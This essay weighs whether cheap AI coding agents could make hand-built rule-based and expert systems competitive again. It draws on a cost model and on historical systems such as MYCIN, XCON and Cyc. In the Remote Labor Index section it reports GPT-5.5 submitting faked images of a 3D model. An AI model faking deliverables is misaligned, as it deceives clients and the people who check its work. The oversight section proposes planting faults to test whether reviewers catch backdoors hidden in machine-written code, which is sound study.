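# Whether cheap AI engineering labor would revive hand-built and specialized AI systems

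## The question and the ideas it rests on

People can give a computer a skill by writing it down as explicit rules and procedures, or by having the machine learn it from data or practice. Hand-written knowledge dominated much of early artificial intelligence (AI), but learned systems have since displaced it in most fields. The high cost of hiring skilled engineers may have been one reason. Language models now write and maintain software cheaply, so some researchers ask whether explicit, purpose-built AI systems are worth building again.

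The arcade game Breakout shows the difference between the two approaches. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen, bounces a ball into a wall of bricks and scores for each brick the ball breaks. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, describes a Breakout program made entirely of readable rules, which OpenAI's programming tool Codex wrote. Its central rule is school geometry. For a ball at horizontal position $x$ and height $y$, moving at speeds $v_x$ and $v_y$ towards a paddle at height $y_p$, the program computes the landing point

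$$x_{\text{land}} = x + v_x \cdot \frac{y_p - y}{v_y},$$

corrects it for bounces off the side walls, and steers the paddle there. Another rule deals with a ball that has settled into a repeating path and no longer hits bricks: after a long stretch without points, the program shifts its target slightly to knock the ball out of the loop. The finished program scores 864, the maximum.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by contrast, describes training a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers known as weights, on several games including Breakout. The network receives the raw pixels of the screen, with no built-in definition of a ball, and outputs an estimate of future reward. In Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, the developers of a 2015 system of this kind report that it excelled at Breakout and many other games. But whatever such a network has learned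 about bouncing balls is spread across its weights, so an engineer can't find out why the paddle moved left by looking up a line of code.

### Explicit, specialist and general

A knowledge-engineered system is a program whose competence comes from explicitly written rules, models or procedures rather than trained network weights. The rule-based Breakout player is one, even though a machine wrote its rules. An expert system is a knowledge-engineered system that applies rules taken from human specialists to one domain, such as medical diagnosis. A specialist system is any system, explicit or learned, built for one domain or task. A general method, such as search or learning, applies across domains and improves with more computation.

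Whether a system is explicit or learned is a separate question from whether it is specialist or general. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the Atari researchers used the same network architecture and training procedure for every game, yet a network trained for one game could not play another well. The general method had produced a set of specialist systems. In chess, a person writes the program's search procedure line by line, but search is still a general method because the program plays better whenever it has the computing power to look further ahead.

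### How reinforcement learning and coding agents work

The Atari network learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each time step $t$ the learner receives an observation (the screen), chooses an action (a paddle movement) and receives a number, the reward $r_t$ (points). Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps observations to actions. The reward function is the formula that scores behavior. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards, commonly written

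$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode, such as one game, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance events. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Atari researchers used a variant called Q-learning, in which the network estimates the total future reward of each possible action and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. After each move, the training procedure compares the old estimate with the sum of the reward received and the estimate for the new situation, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this over a very large number of moves.

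A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes, runs and revises code in a loop with tools and feedback. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's Codex. The software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends them to the model as a text prompt. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command on the user's machine. After a tool request, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. The main product is often the code the agent has written or changed along the way. The prompt grows with every round, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text, so Codex condenses the history when it passes a set length.

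In a game, the loop is to run a policy, inspect the score and the replay, and edit the rules. Weng calls this heuristic learning. It produces a programmatic policy, which is ordinary code that maps observations to actions. No network weights change during the process, and the finished Breakout program runs without a language model.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known case against building knowledge into AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

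His explanation is largely economic. The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to work as if their supply were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on human knowledge.

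Sutton sums up the history in four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further work. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. Sutton grants that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict in principle, but he argues that in practice they compete for researchers' time. He adds that built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it less able to use more computation.

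Four fields supply the evidence:

- **Chess.** The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search with special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, and the result dismayed them.
- **Go.** The same pattern followed about 20 years later. Enormous efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge proved irrelevant, or worse, once developers applied search at scale and let programs learn by playing against themselves.
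- **Speech recognition.** In a competition that the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Computer vision.** Early researchers had programs look for edges, simple geometric solids or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks keep only a few structural assumptions and perform much better.

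Sutton also makes an argument that does not depend on prices. He holds that the contents of minds, such as ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries, are endlessly complex because the outside world is. He concludes that developers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity, and leave out what people have already discovered. If he is right, cheap engineers would help less than one might hope, because they could never finish writing those contents into a system.

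### The reversal argument

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the opposite possibility with Sutton. Patel read the essay as saying that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation. He suggested that once AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers will grow as fast as the supply of computation, and "artisanal" solutions might become rational again. Sutton was unpersuaded. He replied that such an AI would mean the problem had already been solved ("Then we're done"), and that the Go program AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge. But he also described the bitter lesson as an empirical observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next 70.

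Patel's version assumes artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities. A more modest version needs only competent coding agents, and it has four premises:

1. Knowledge-engineered systems lost to learned ones partly because the skilled labor to build and maintain them was expensive.
2. Coding agents make that labor cheap.
3. Knowledge-engineered systems therefore become competitive again, at least in some domains.
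4. Because these systems are explicit, people can oversee them more easily than they can oversee neural networks.

The argument depends on how much "partly" covers. If labor costs explain only a small share of the earlier defeat of hand-built systems, then removing those costs leaves most of the gap in place, and premise 3 fails even though premises 1 and 2 are true. The claim about oversight depends less on that share. It could justify choosing an explicit system that performs somewhat worse than a network, but not one that fails at the job.

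### What evidence would test the premises

Those who think labor was the obstacle to building AI systems by hand point to the effort that older systems took. The online essay *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* cites IBM's question-answering system Watson, which took a large team of experts four years. It guesses that someone could get similar performance in an afternoon by giving GPT-2, an early language model, some extra training. Weng emphasizes upkeep more than construction, because a new rule fixes one case and breaks another, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything.

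*Why GOFAI failed* (2023; GOFAI stands for "good old-fashioned AI") gives the most general form of the price explanation. Reaching a given level of performance takes a given amount of optimization effort, which can come from people or machines, and machine effort became cheap. But the essay also gives grounds for a rival explanation. Data from the natural world seem to contain endless, ever rarer complications, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is much better than a human at handling them.

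Historical records could help show whether hand-built systems stalled because labor was expensive or because of complexity. If generously staffed projects stalled at about the same level as thinly staffed ones, wages were not the main obstacle. Researchers can also now test this directly by fixing a task, letting coding agents add and revise rules without a time limit, and plotting performance against the amount of labor. Steady gains would favor the labor explanation. A curve that flattened far below the performance of learned systems would look like Sutton's plateau, although it might also reflect the limits of the particular agent.

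**Is the labor cheap?** Running a coding agent is only part of the cost. Someone still has to specify the task, check the result and pay for repairs when conditions change. Someone also has to put specialists' knowledge into explicit, usable form. The difficulty and cost of doing this, known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, may persist even when code costs almost nothing. The useful comparison is between the total cost over the system's life and that of a learned alternative, which may also be getting cheaper. A 2026 article at Econlib, an economics site, describes computing capital and human insight as complements, with people now shaping and steering learned systems instead of encoding intelligence directly, as they once did. If coding agents can do some of that steering, they lower the cost of both kinds of system, and engineered systems gain only if their cost falls further than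 that of learned systems.

Testing whether engineered systems can compete requires a comparison on the same task with similar resources. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on simulated tasks ranging from StarCraft battles to small grid worlds. They had a coding agent read each simulation's source code and write a policy, then compared its programs with reinforcement learning under matched budgets of experience. On tasks where the agent could practice, every simulated step whose outcome it could see counted toward its budget. They scored the finished programs on held-out random starting conditions and did not show the agent those scores. The programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning with substantially less experience.

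This design is much better than comparing headline scores, but it leaves important questions open. A budget counted in simulated steps measures only experience and omits the computation that the coding agent uses. Most real tasks do not come with source code. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents without access to it, to separate the benefit of reading the code from the agent's general skill at writing policies. Fresh random starts stay within the design envelope, the range of conditions a system was built and tested for, so they reveal little about brittleness, a sharp loss of performance just outside that range.

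Whether a hand-built system can compete depends as much on the task as on the design. *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, a blog post on Sutton's essay, recommends explicit logic wherever people understand a problem well enough to write down its requirements, even if there are a great many. ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs, is at the other extreme. Weng, who is enthusiastic about code policies, cannot imagine an agent solving it in pure Python without a neural network. A convincing test would have to include both kinds of task.

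**Are explicit systems easier to oversee?** *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* argues that they are, by analogy with mathematics, where a reader can check a proof without trusting the mathematician. A language model that nobody fully understands could write a medical expert system, and reviewers might be able to establish that no input leads that system to recommend homeopathy. They could be much less sure of this for the language model itself. One commenter replied that interesting tasks have many edge cases, and doubted that a collection of ad hoc rules would be more robust than a trained model, even if the rules' failures were easier to understand.

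Researchers need to measure legibility, the degree to which a person can work out from the system itself what it will do and why. Short code does not guarantee legibility. Weng warns that an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other may be harder to maintain than a well-organized one of 500 lines. Researchers could give people an unfamiliar program, ask them to predict its behavior in new cases, and compare their accuracy with that of people who study a neural network using the best available tools. They should also plant faults for the reviewers to find, because the case for oversight assumes that reviewers would catch any backdoor the model hid in the code it wrote.

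## Working out when an engineered system is worth its cost

Suppose a company needs a program that routes repair requests to the right crew. It can have coding agents write explicit rules or train a model on past requests. If both would work equally well, the better choice is the one that costs less over its working life, and writing the first version of the code may be a small part of that cost.

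### A lifetime cost model

Let the system stay in service for $T$ years and handle $n$ requests a year. The engineered version costs

$$C_E = w(B + mT) + H_0 + hT + r_E\,nT.$$

Here $B$ is the number of hours a competent engineer would need to build the system, and $m$ is the number of hours they would need each year to maintain it. Each hour costs $w$. When an agent does the work, $w$ is what the buyer pays, including for failed attempts, to get as much done as the engineer would in an hour. $H_0$ is the cost of the people who specify the system and review it before release, $h$ is the yearly cost of human review after that, and $r_E$ is the running cost per request.

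The learned version costs

$$C_L = D + K + RT + r_L\,nT,$$

where $D$ is the cost of collecting, labeling and checking data, $K$ is the computation for training, $R$ is the yearly cost of retraining (fresh data included) and $r_L$ is the running cost per request. Setting the two totals equal and solving for $w$ gives the break-even price of labor:

$$w^* = \frac{D + K + RT - H_0 - hT + (r_L - r_E)\,nT}{B + mT}.$$

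The engineered system is cheaper below $w^*$. This table uses invented numbers for a system that runs for five years and handles a million requests a year.

| | Engineered | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 4,000 hours ($B$) | $100,000 for data ($D$), $20,000 for training ($K$) |
| Upkeep per year | 1,000 hours ($m$) | $30,000 ($R$) |
| Human specification and first review | $60,000 ($H_0$) | included in $D$ |
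| Human review per year | $20,000 ($h$) | included in $R$ |
| Running cost per request | $0.0001 ($r_E$) | $0.01 ($r_L$) |

The learned system costs $320,000. The engineered one needs 9,000 hours of labor plus $160,500 for everything else, so $w^*$ is about $17.70 an hour. With human engineers at $100 an hour, the engineered system would cost $1,060,500, more than three times as much as the learned one. Agents at $5 an hour would bring that down to $205,500, which is $114,500 less than the learned system.

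The break-even price depends heavily on the other numbers. With ten million requests a year, the learned system's higher running cost raises $w^*$ to about $67. But agents can also clean data and manage training runs, and if they halved $D$, $K$ and $R$, the break-even price would drop to $2.72. If the learned system's total cost fell below $160,500, the engineered system would be more expensive even if labor were free.

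### Human work and the price of compute

The $160,500 is mostly the cost of people, and it puts a floor under the total. Suppose human specification and review make up a fraction $f$ of a system's original cost, and agents make all the rest $s$ times cheaper. The total then falls by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}.$$

If $f$ is 20 percent and agents are ten times cheaper than engineers, the total cost falls about 3.6-fold. Even if the agents are free, it falls at most fivefold. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program when some of its steps must run one after another. The fivefold limit assumes that review stays the same. If unfamiliar machine-written code took twice as long to review, human work would come to 40 percent of the original cost, and free agents would reduce the total by at most a factor of 2.5.

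Agents run on the same kind of hardware that trains neural networks, so cheaper computation lowers the cost of both the engineered system and the learned one. The cost of having an agent do an engineer's hour of work is $w = cq$, where $c$ is the price of a unit of computation and $q$ is the number of units the agent uses. A fall in $c$ lowers $w$, but it also lowers $K$, $r_L$ and part of $R$. In the example with agents at $10 an hour, halving $c$ saves about $45,000 on the engineered system and $35,000 on training and running the learned one. It also halves the computation part of the $150,000 retraining bill, so the learned system gains more if that part is above about $20,000.

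If computation became almost free, the comparison would be between the human work of specifying and reviewing code and that of collecting and labeling data. Better agents lower $q$, which helps the engineered system more directly, but they are also better at preparing training data.

### What the labor costs now, and what it can do

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is four times the median for comparable models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On Artificial Analysis' test tasks, Fable at its highest effort setting took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, or about $36 per hour of running time. At that rate, an agent would have to do two hours of an engineer's work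 every hour to reach the break-even price in the example. This is only a rough guide, because benchmark tasks differ from engineering jobs.

Agents have done some of their largest jobs in formalization, which means rewriting a mathematical proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant for the same job. The agents' output came to about six billion tokens, which would cost $240,000 at Fable 5.2's price, or roughly $8 for each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the proof. Input would add to that cost, perhaps heavily, because the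 model read about 100 tokens for every one it wrote on Artificial Analysis's tasks, although stored input gets a 98 percent discount. By November, Fable 5.2 had formalized the proof in 30 hours.

Two months after the Fermat run, the company Axiom Math finished a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, which the team had to resolve.

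People had already formalized one part of this proof, the Feit–Thompson theorem, which provides a human baseline. That work took 15 people six years, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The report also describes a team led from Tsinghua University whose agents formalized that theorem and three others in seven months. In early September, a member of the team thought formalizing the full classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced that it had done so the following month.

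People still contributed to these projects. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 human contributors and mention an initial blueprint that the team gave the agents. If all 31 had worked on each of the 24 days, they would have put in about two person-years. The Feit–Thompson project could have used up to 90 person-years. The human share was even smaller for Fermat. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and otherwise occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

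### Why jobs with an automatic checker cheapen first

Formalization got cheap early because Lean does nearly all of the checking. Suppose an attempt costs $a$, checking it costs $v$, and a fraction $p$ of attempts are good. If the check is never wrong and the attempts are independent, a good result costs on average

$$\frac{a + v}{p}.$$

Suppose an agent's attempt costs $5 and succeeds one time in five. If an automatic check costs a cent per attempt, a good result costs about $25. If an expert charges $60 to examine each attempt, a good result costs $325, and making the agent free would only reduce that to $300. An automatic check can also show an agent where an attempt went wrong, so that the next one starts from a better position, and it lets many agents build on each other's results without examining them again.

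But a checker can only test what someone has stated. Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In the Fermat run, agents usually reviewed a statement before other agents worked on it, and caught several false ones. A separate program confirmed that the final theorem matched the standard statement in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The checker for a knowledge-engineered system might be a simulator or a set of tests, and neither covers a requirement that nobody wrote down.

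Correct code can also be hard to maintain. Anthropic notes that the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. This matters little for a finished proof, since a theorem does not change, but poorly organized code raises $m$ for a system that someone must revise every year.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tests for this kind of quality. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks based on their own projects and decided what would make a change acceptable (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A solution that fails any essential condition gets zero, and other solutions get a weighted score. On the harder second version, the best model scored 45.5 percent at its release in October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

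Cognition, which sells a coding agent, finds that models struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. One of its criteria is whether an agent fixes a bug both where the user reported it and in a sibling piece of code that the user didn't mention. In a rule-based system, an agent that fixes only the reported case leaves a bug that can cause another failure.

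The benchmark's standard is higher than everyday engineering practice, so the score does not show how far agents fall short of ordinary engineers. In 80 percent of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, and reviewers often found edge cases that the original changes had missed.

FrontierCode results also show that how far the price falls depends on how hard the work is. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presented a coding model that came within a point of Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the benchmark, at 64 percent lower cost. On FrontierCode 2.0, that model's score fell from 50.0 to 23.9 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 54.6 to 45.5 percent. A buyer who estimates $w$ from a cheap model's results on easier tasks will underestimate the cost of hard ones.

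The Remote Labor Index covers work much further from programming. It has 240 real freelance projects, worth more than $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, 3D modeling and video. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept what the agent delivers. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the acceptance rate was 2.5 percent for the best agent in October 2025 and 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

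In the July round, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it had spent the full allowance every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, more than the $600 that the average project was worth. If acceptance rose to 40 percent with the same allowance, each would cost $375. Neither figure includes the cost of sorting good work from bad, which the index's developers found they could not leave to AI. Automatic graders overstated GPT-5.5's acceptance rate almost threefold. In one 3D modeling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself.

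The result is similar for research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The price of AI labor therefore depends on how the system can be evaluated. If a simulator or a trusted set of tests can do it, $w$ may already be well below the break-even point. But when only a specialist can tell a good rule from a bad one, most of the cost is in $H_0$ and $h$, which cheaper agents do not reduce.

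### Did maintenance doom hand-written rules?

Weng's complaint about the upkeep of heuristics, or hand-written rules, is in effect that $m$ was too high. Weng also argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* that many heuristics were never too weak for the job, and compares coding agents to the machines that replaced hand spinning. The repair-routing example is consistent with this argument. At $100 an hour, the repair-routing system would lose to the learned one even if the first version were free, because five years of upkeep and review would still cost $600,000.

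That makes the claim possible, but the evidence for it is thin. Weng offers no maintenance records from older rule systems. The essay's experiments mostly improve programs for games and simulations that never change, so they test building a system more than maintaining it for years. Some of the history suggests that weak performance was the problem instead. The knowledge-based speech recognizers of the 1970s, one of Sutton's examples, lost to statistical methods in a competition that did not depend on long-term maintenance. In Weng's Atari runs, trained networks stayed clearly ahead on several games, even though the agents could revise their rules repeatedly.

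Cheap labor may also buy less maintenance than its price suggests. Weng uses "coupling complexity" to mean the number of interdependent rules, states, tests and past decisions that an agent must consider when it makes a change. If each new rule has to be checked against every earlier one, the total labor for $N$ rules grows roughly as $N^2$, so labor that is 100 times cheaper pays for only 10 times as many rules. If engineers can divide the system into independent modules of limited size, labor grows in proportion to $N$, and the same price cut pays for 100 times as many rules.

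Weng accepts that a system which only grows will eventually exceed what its agent can maintain, and proposes periodically folding accumulated patches back into simpler rules. That takes judgment about design and about the later effects of a change, and Cognition finds agents weak at this. Maintenance problems probably did end some rule systems that performed well enough, but there is little reason to think they fully explain why rule systems lost out. Agents should help most with maintaining systems that divide into modules and come with good tests.

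### The Watson comparison

IBM's Watson took a team four years to build, while GPT-2 supposedly needed only an afternoon of extra training. This comparison is about the effort of building a system, and a supporter of machine-written expert systems could reply that many AI engineers working together might now put 1,000 years of work into such a project over a weekend.

A thousand working years is about two million hours, which would cost $10 million at $5 an hour. To finish in a weekend, the fleet would have to do the work of more than 40,000 engineers at once. Coordinating agents is already difficult at a far smaller scale. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

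The comparison has weaknesses on the other side too. The estimate of an afternoon is a guess, and Watson was not purely hand-written, since it used machine learning to weigh its candidate answers. The estimate also leaves out the cost of creating GPT-2, but that omission reflects a real advantage of general models. The developer pays for training once, and many users then adapt the model to their own purposes, so $K$ is small for each of them. A system engineered for a single domain has to recover its whole building cost in that domain.

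If the guess is roughly right, the Watson case is a poor argument for reviving engineered systems on price. Expert labor was expensive, but the learned alternative became so cheap that specification and review alone could cost more, which would make $w^*$ negative in the formula. A buyer would need another reason to choose the engineered system, such as very heavy use, scarce training data or a need to verify what the program will do.

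## Getting expert knowledge into the system

In the cost model, $H_0$ and $h$ stand for the work of the people who specify and review a system. For an expert system, much of that work is getting a specialist's knowledge into a form that a program can apply. Engineers who did this in the 1970s and 1980s left detailed accounts that show how they spent their time and which hours a coding agent might save.

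### How engineers built an expert system

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and how to treat it. Its medical knowledge was stored as if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied those rules to a patient. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the researchers' 1984 book on MYCIN, explains that they had learned the value of this separation from DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program. DENDRAL's first version stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a function, so adding a new element meant editing code.

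Users could type a MYCIN rule in stylized English. One rule from the chapter, RULE200, has five conditions: the sample came from the blood, the organism gives a negative result on the Gram stain (a standard lab test), it is rod-shaped, it grows without oxygen, and it entered the body through the gut. If all five are met, the organism is probably a *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

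MYCIN reasoned backward from a question. To identify an organism, the inference engine went through these steps:

1. Look up every rule whose conclusion concerns an organism's identity. RULE200 is one of them.
2. Drop the rule if the facts so far already contradict one of its conditions.
3. Take the conditions in turn. If other rules could settle a condition, try those rules in the same way. Otherwise, ask the physician.
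4. If all five conditions hold, record evidence of 0.9 for *Bacteroides*.

If the physician was only 0.7 certain that the organism came from the gut, the engine multiplied the two numbers and recorded 0.63. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties $c_1$ and $c_2$, it combined them as

$$c_1 + c_2(1 - c_1).$$

In MYCIN, two rules that each gave 0.1 for *Streptococcus* came to 0.19, just under the cutoff of 0.2, so the organism could not go on the list of suspects without further evidence. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, concedes that these numbers mix how likely an infection is with how dangerous it would be to leave untreated, so they are not probabilities.

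The rules came out of long interviews. A knowledge engineer, usually a programmer who had learned enough medicine to ask useful questions, first worked out with a specialist which concepts the program needed. The researchers found this the hardest step. The specialist then proposed a rule or a correction, and the engineer entered it and reran old cases to see whether any advice had got worse. The specialist tried new cases until something went wrong, and the two repeated the process.

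### What MYCIN, XCON and Cyc took to build

MYCIN grew to 450 rules and about 1,000 facts in tables. *Major Lessons from This Work* doesn't give the total hours of work, but it mentions six doctoral dissertations on MYCIN and related programs and at least as much effort by people who were not working for degrees. When outside experts rated MYCIN's advice on difficult cases, they disagreed with it no more often than they disagreed with the advice of Stanford's own infectious disease specialists.

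The MYCIN team shelved its knowledge base in 1978 without testing it on a hospital ward. A consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, the program needed expensive computers, and it covered too few infections to be worth the trouble. Cheaper labor could have widened its coverage, but the number of questions rose as the knowledge base grew. MYCIN is therefore weak evidence that expert systems failed because of labor costs.

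XCON, first called R1, is better evidence. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers choose from hundreds of computer parts, so nearly every order raised new questions about which parts would work together and where each should go. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott describes writing a first version with about 250 rules at Carnegie Mellon University in three person-months. Discussing its mistakes with DEC's experts brought it to 750 rules, and the total effort was less than a person-year. The rules were complex, and one that McDermott prints has eight conditions, covering such things as the type of module, the free slots and the electrical load.

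DEC then had six experts check XCON's output on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and judged it ready for regular use. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among five groups. Two were input errors and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The other three were wrong part descriptions, wrong rules and missing rules, so faults in XCON's knowledge affected roughly a quarter of orders.

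DEC set up a group of 12 to look after XCON, which one person had largely written. The people who maintained the rules needed about three months to become proficient in the programming language. In *R1 And Beyond*, DEC engineer Polit estimates that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. By then XCON had 2,500 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 by 1987, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language to make its successor easier to maintain.

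Weng argued that upkeep held back hand-written rules but gave no maintenance records. Some exist for XCON, and they include a precedent for Weng's proposal to fold accumulated patches back into simpler rules. In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in about four person-months, cutting it from 750 rules to 500 while adding some abilities. By the end of the year, new features and corrections had brought it to 850 rules.

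Cyc was a far larger project. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense, such as the fact that a person has to be awake to eat. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reports that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written statements. Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) puts the total at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of statements. Liu's critical essay *Cyc* gives figures of 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million.

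Those figures come to less than $7 a rule and, with 2,000 hours in a working year, seven or eight rules an hour. At $5 an hour, the price of agent labor in the earlier example, the same four million hours would cost $20 million. But more hours were probably not what Cyc needed. Lenat had expected a million hand-written statements to be enough for machine learning and language understanding to take over much of the work from the mid-1990s. Nearly three decades later, people were still checking every statement by hand. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence, a problem Liu says the company's secrecy made worse. This fits Sutton's view that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, though MYCIN and XCON show that it may be possible to write down the knowledge a narrow job requires.

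Cyc's managers also tried larger teams and found that total output generally fell, because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer. Large groups of AI agents could have similar problems, as Anthropic's agents did at first when working on Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Feigenbaum's diagnosis

In the late 1970s, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped create DENDRAL, drew on such projects to argue that an expert system's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains, and much less from its reasoning method. If so, the main obstacle to better systems is the difficulty of getting knowledge from experts into the program, known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

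MYCIN supports the first half of the diagnosis. Its builders were somewhat surprised that simple backward reasoning was enough for expert-level advice. Cyc complicates the diagnosis, because its very large store of knowledge made reasoning a problem again. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc needed more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning programs to answer questions quickly. The team turned off Cyc's general theorem prover after it had timed out on over a million queries in a row.

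Coding agents make it worth splitting the bottleneck into parts, because "acquiring knowledge" covers several jobs that depend on people to very different degrees.

**Finding the knowledge.** DEC had no single source for the facts XCON needed on 420 parts, and gathering them took about three person-months. The MYCIN team considered having a program read simplified versions of journal articles, but concluded that simplifying an article would take as much thought as writing the rules. Language models remove that step because they can read ordinary prose. Axiom's formalization project shows that agents can handle a large specialist literature well, although mathematicians write down far more of their reasoning than most professionals do. People still have to collect any facts that nobody has recorded.

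Common sense was hard to find for a different reason. Lenat points out that textbooks and encyclopedias leave it out because readers already have it. Cyc's staff recovered it by studying what writers took for granted. For example, someone reading about a horse being led into a barn while "its head was still wet" has to know that horses have heads and barns do not. A language model can produce thousands of statements like that one, so AI labor probably removes most of this job too.

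DEC's experts insisted that they had told McDermott everything relevant to two parts of the task, but they had left things out, which they remembered only when they saw the program make mistakes. Most of what they left out concerned special situations, which required twice as many rules in XCON as the basic job. An agent can speed this up by generating unusual cases, proposing rules for them and showing an expert the results. The expert still has to judge those results, so their work shifts from answering questions to reviewing cases.

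Experts may not have time to put their knowledge into the system. The MYCIN team built TEIRESIAS, a tool that let specialists correct rules without an engineer, but the team's medical collaborators never used the whole program routinely. The researchers found that experts seemed to have less time to spare as the subject became more complex. A language model is much easier to talk to than TEIRESIAS was, but specialists would still have limited time to talk to it.

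Sometimes there is no expert to ask. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, note that the usual method assumes that the knowledge exists and that someone can put it into words. They were working on chip design, where the methods were still under development. In such a field, somebody has to create the knowledge through experiment. Agents can help when a simulator or its source code is available, but otherwise this part of the bottleneck remains.

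**Settling disagreements.** The MYCIN team had no tool for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts. Its best solution was to appoint a "czar" who had the last word on the knowledge base. Some conflicts are only apparent. When a new statement seemed to contradict an old one, Cyc's staff often found that the two were true in different contexts, such as different years, and recorded each in its own context. An agent could do much of that sorting. But if two specialists would treat the same patient differently, someone with authority still has to choose, even when engineering labor is cheap.

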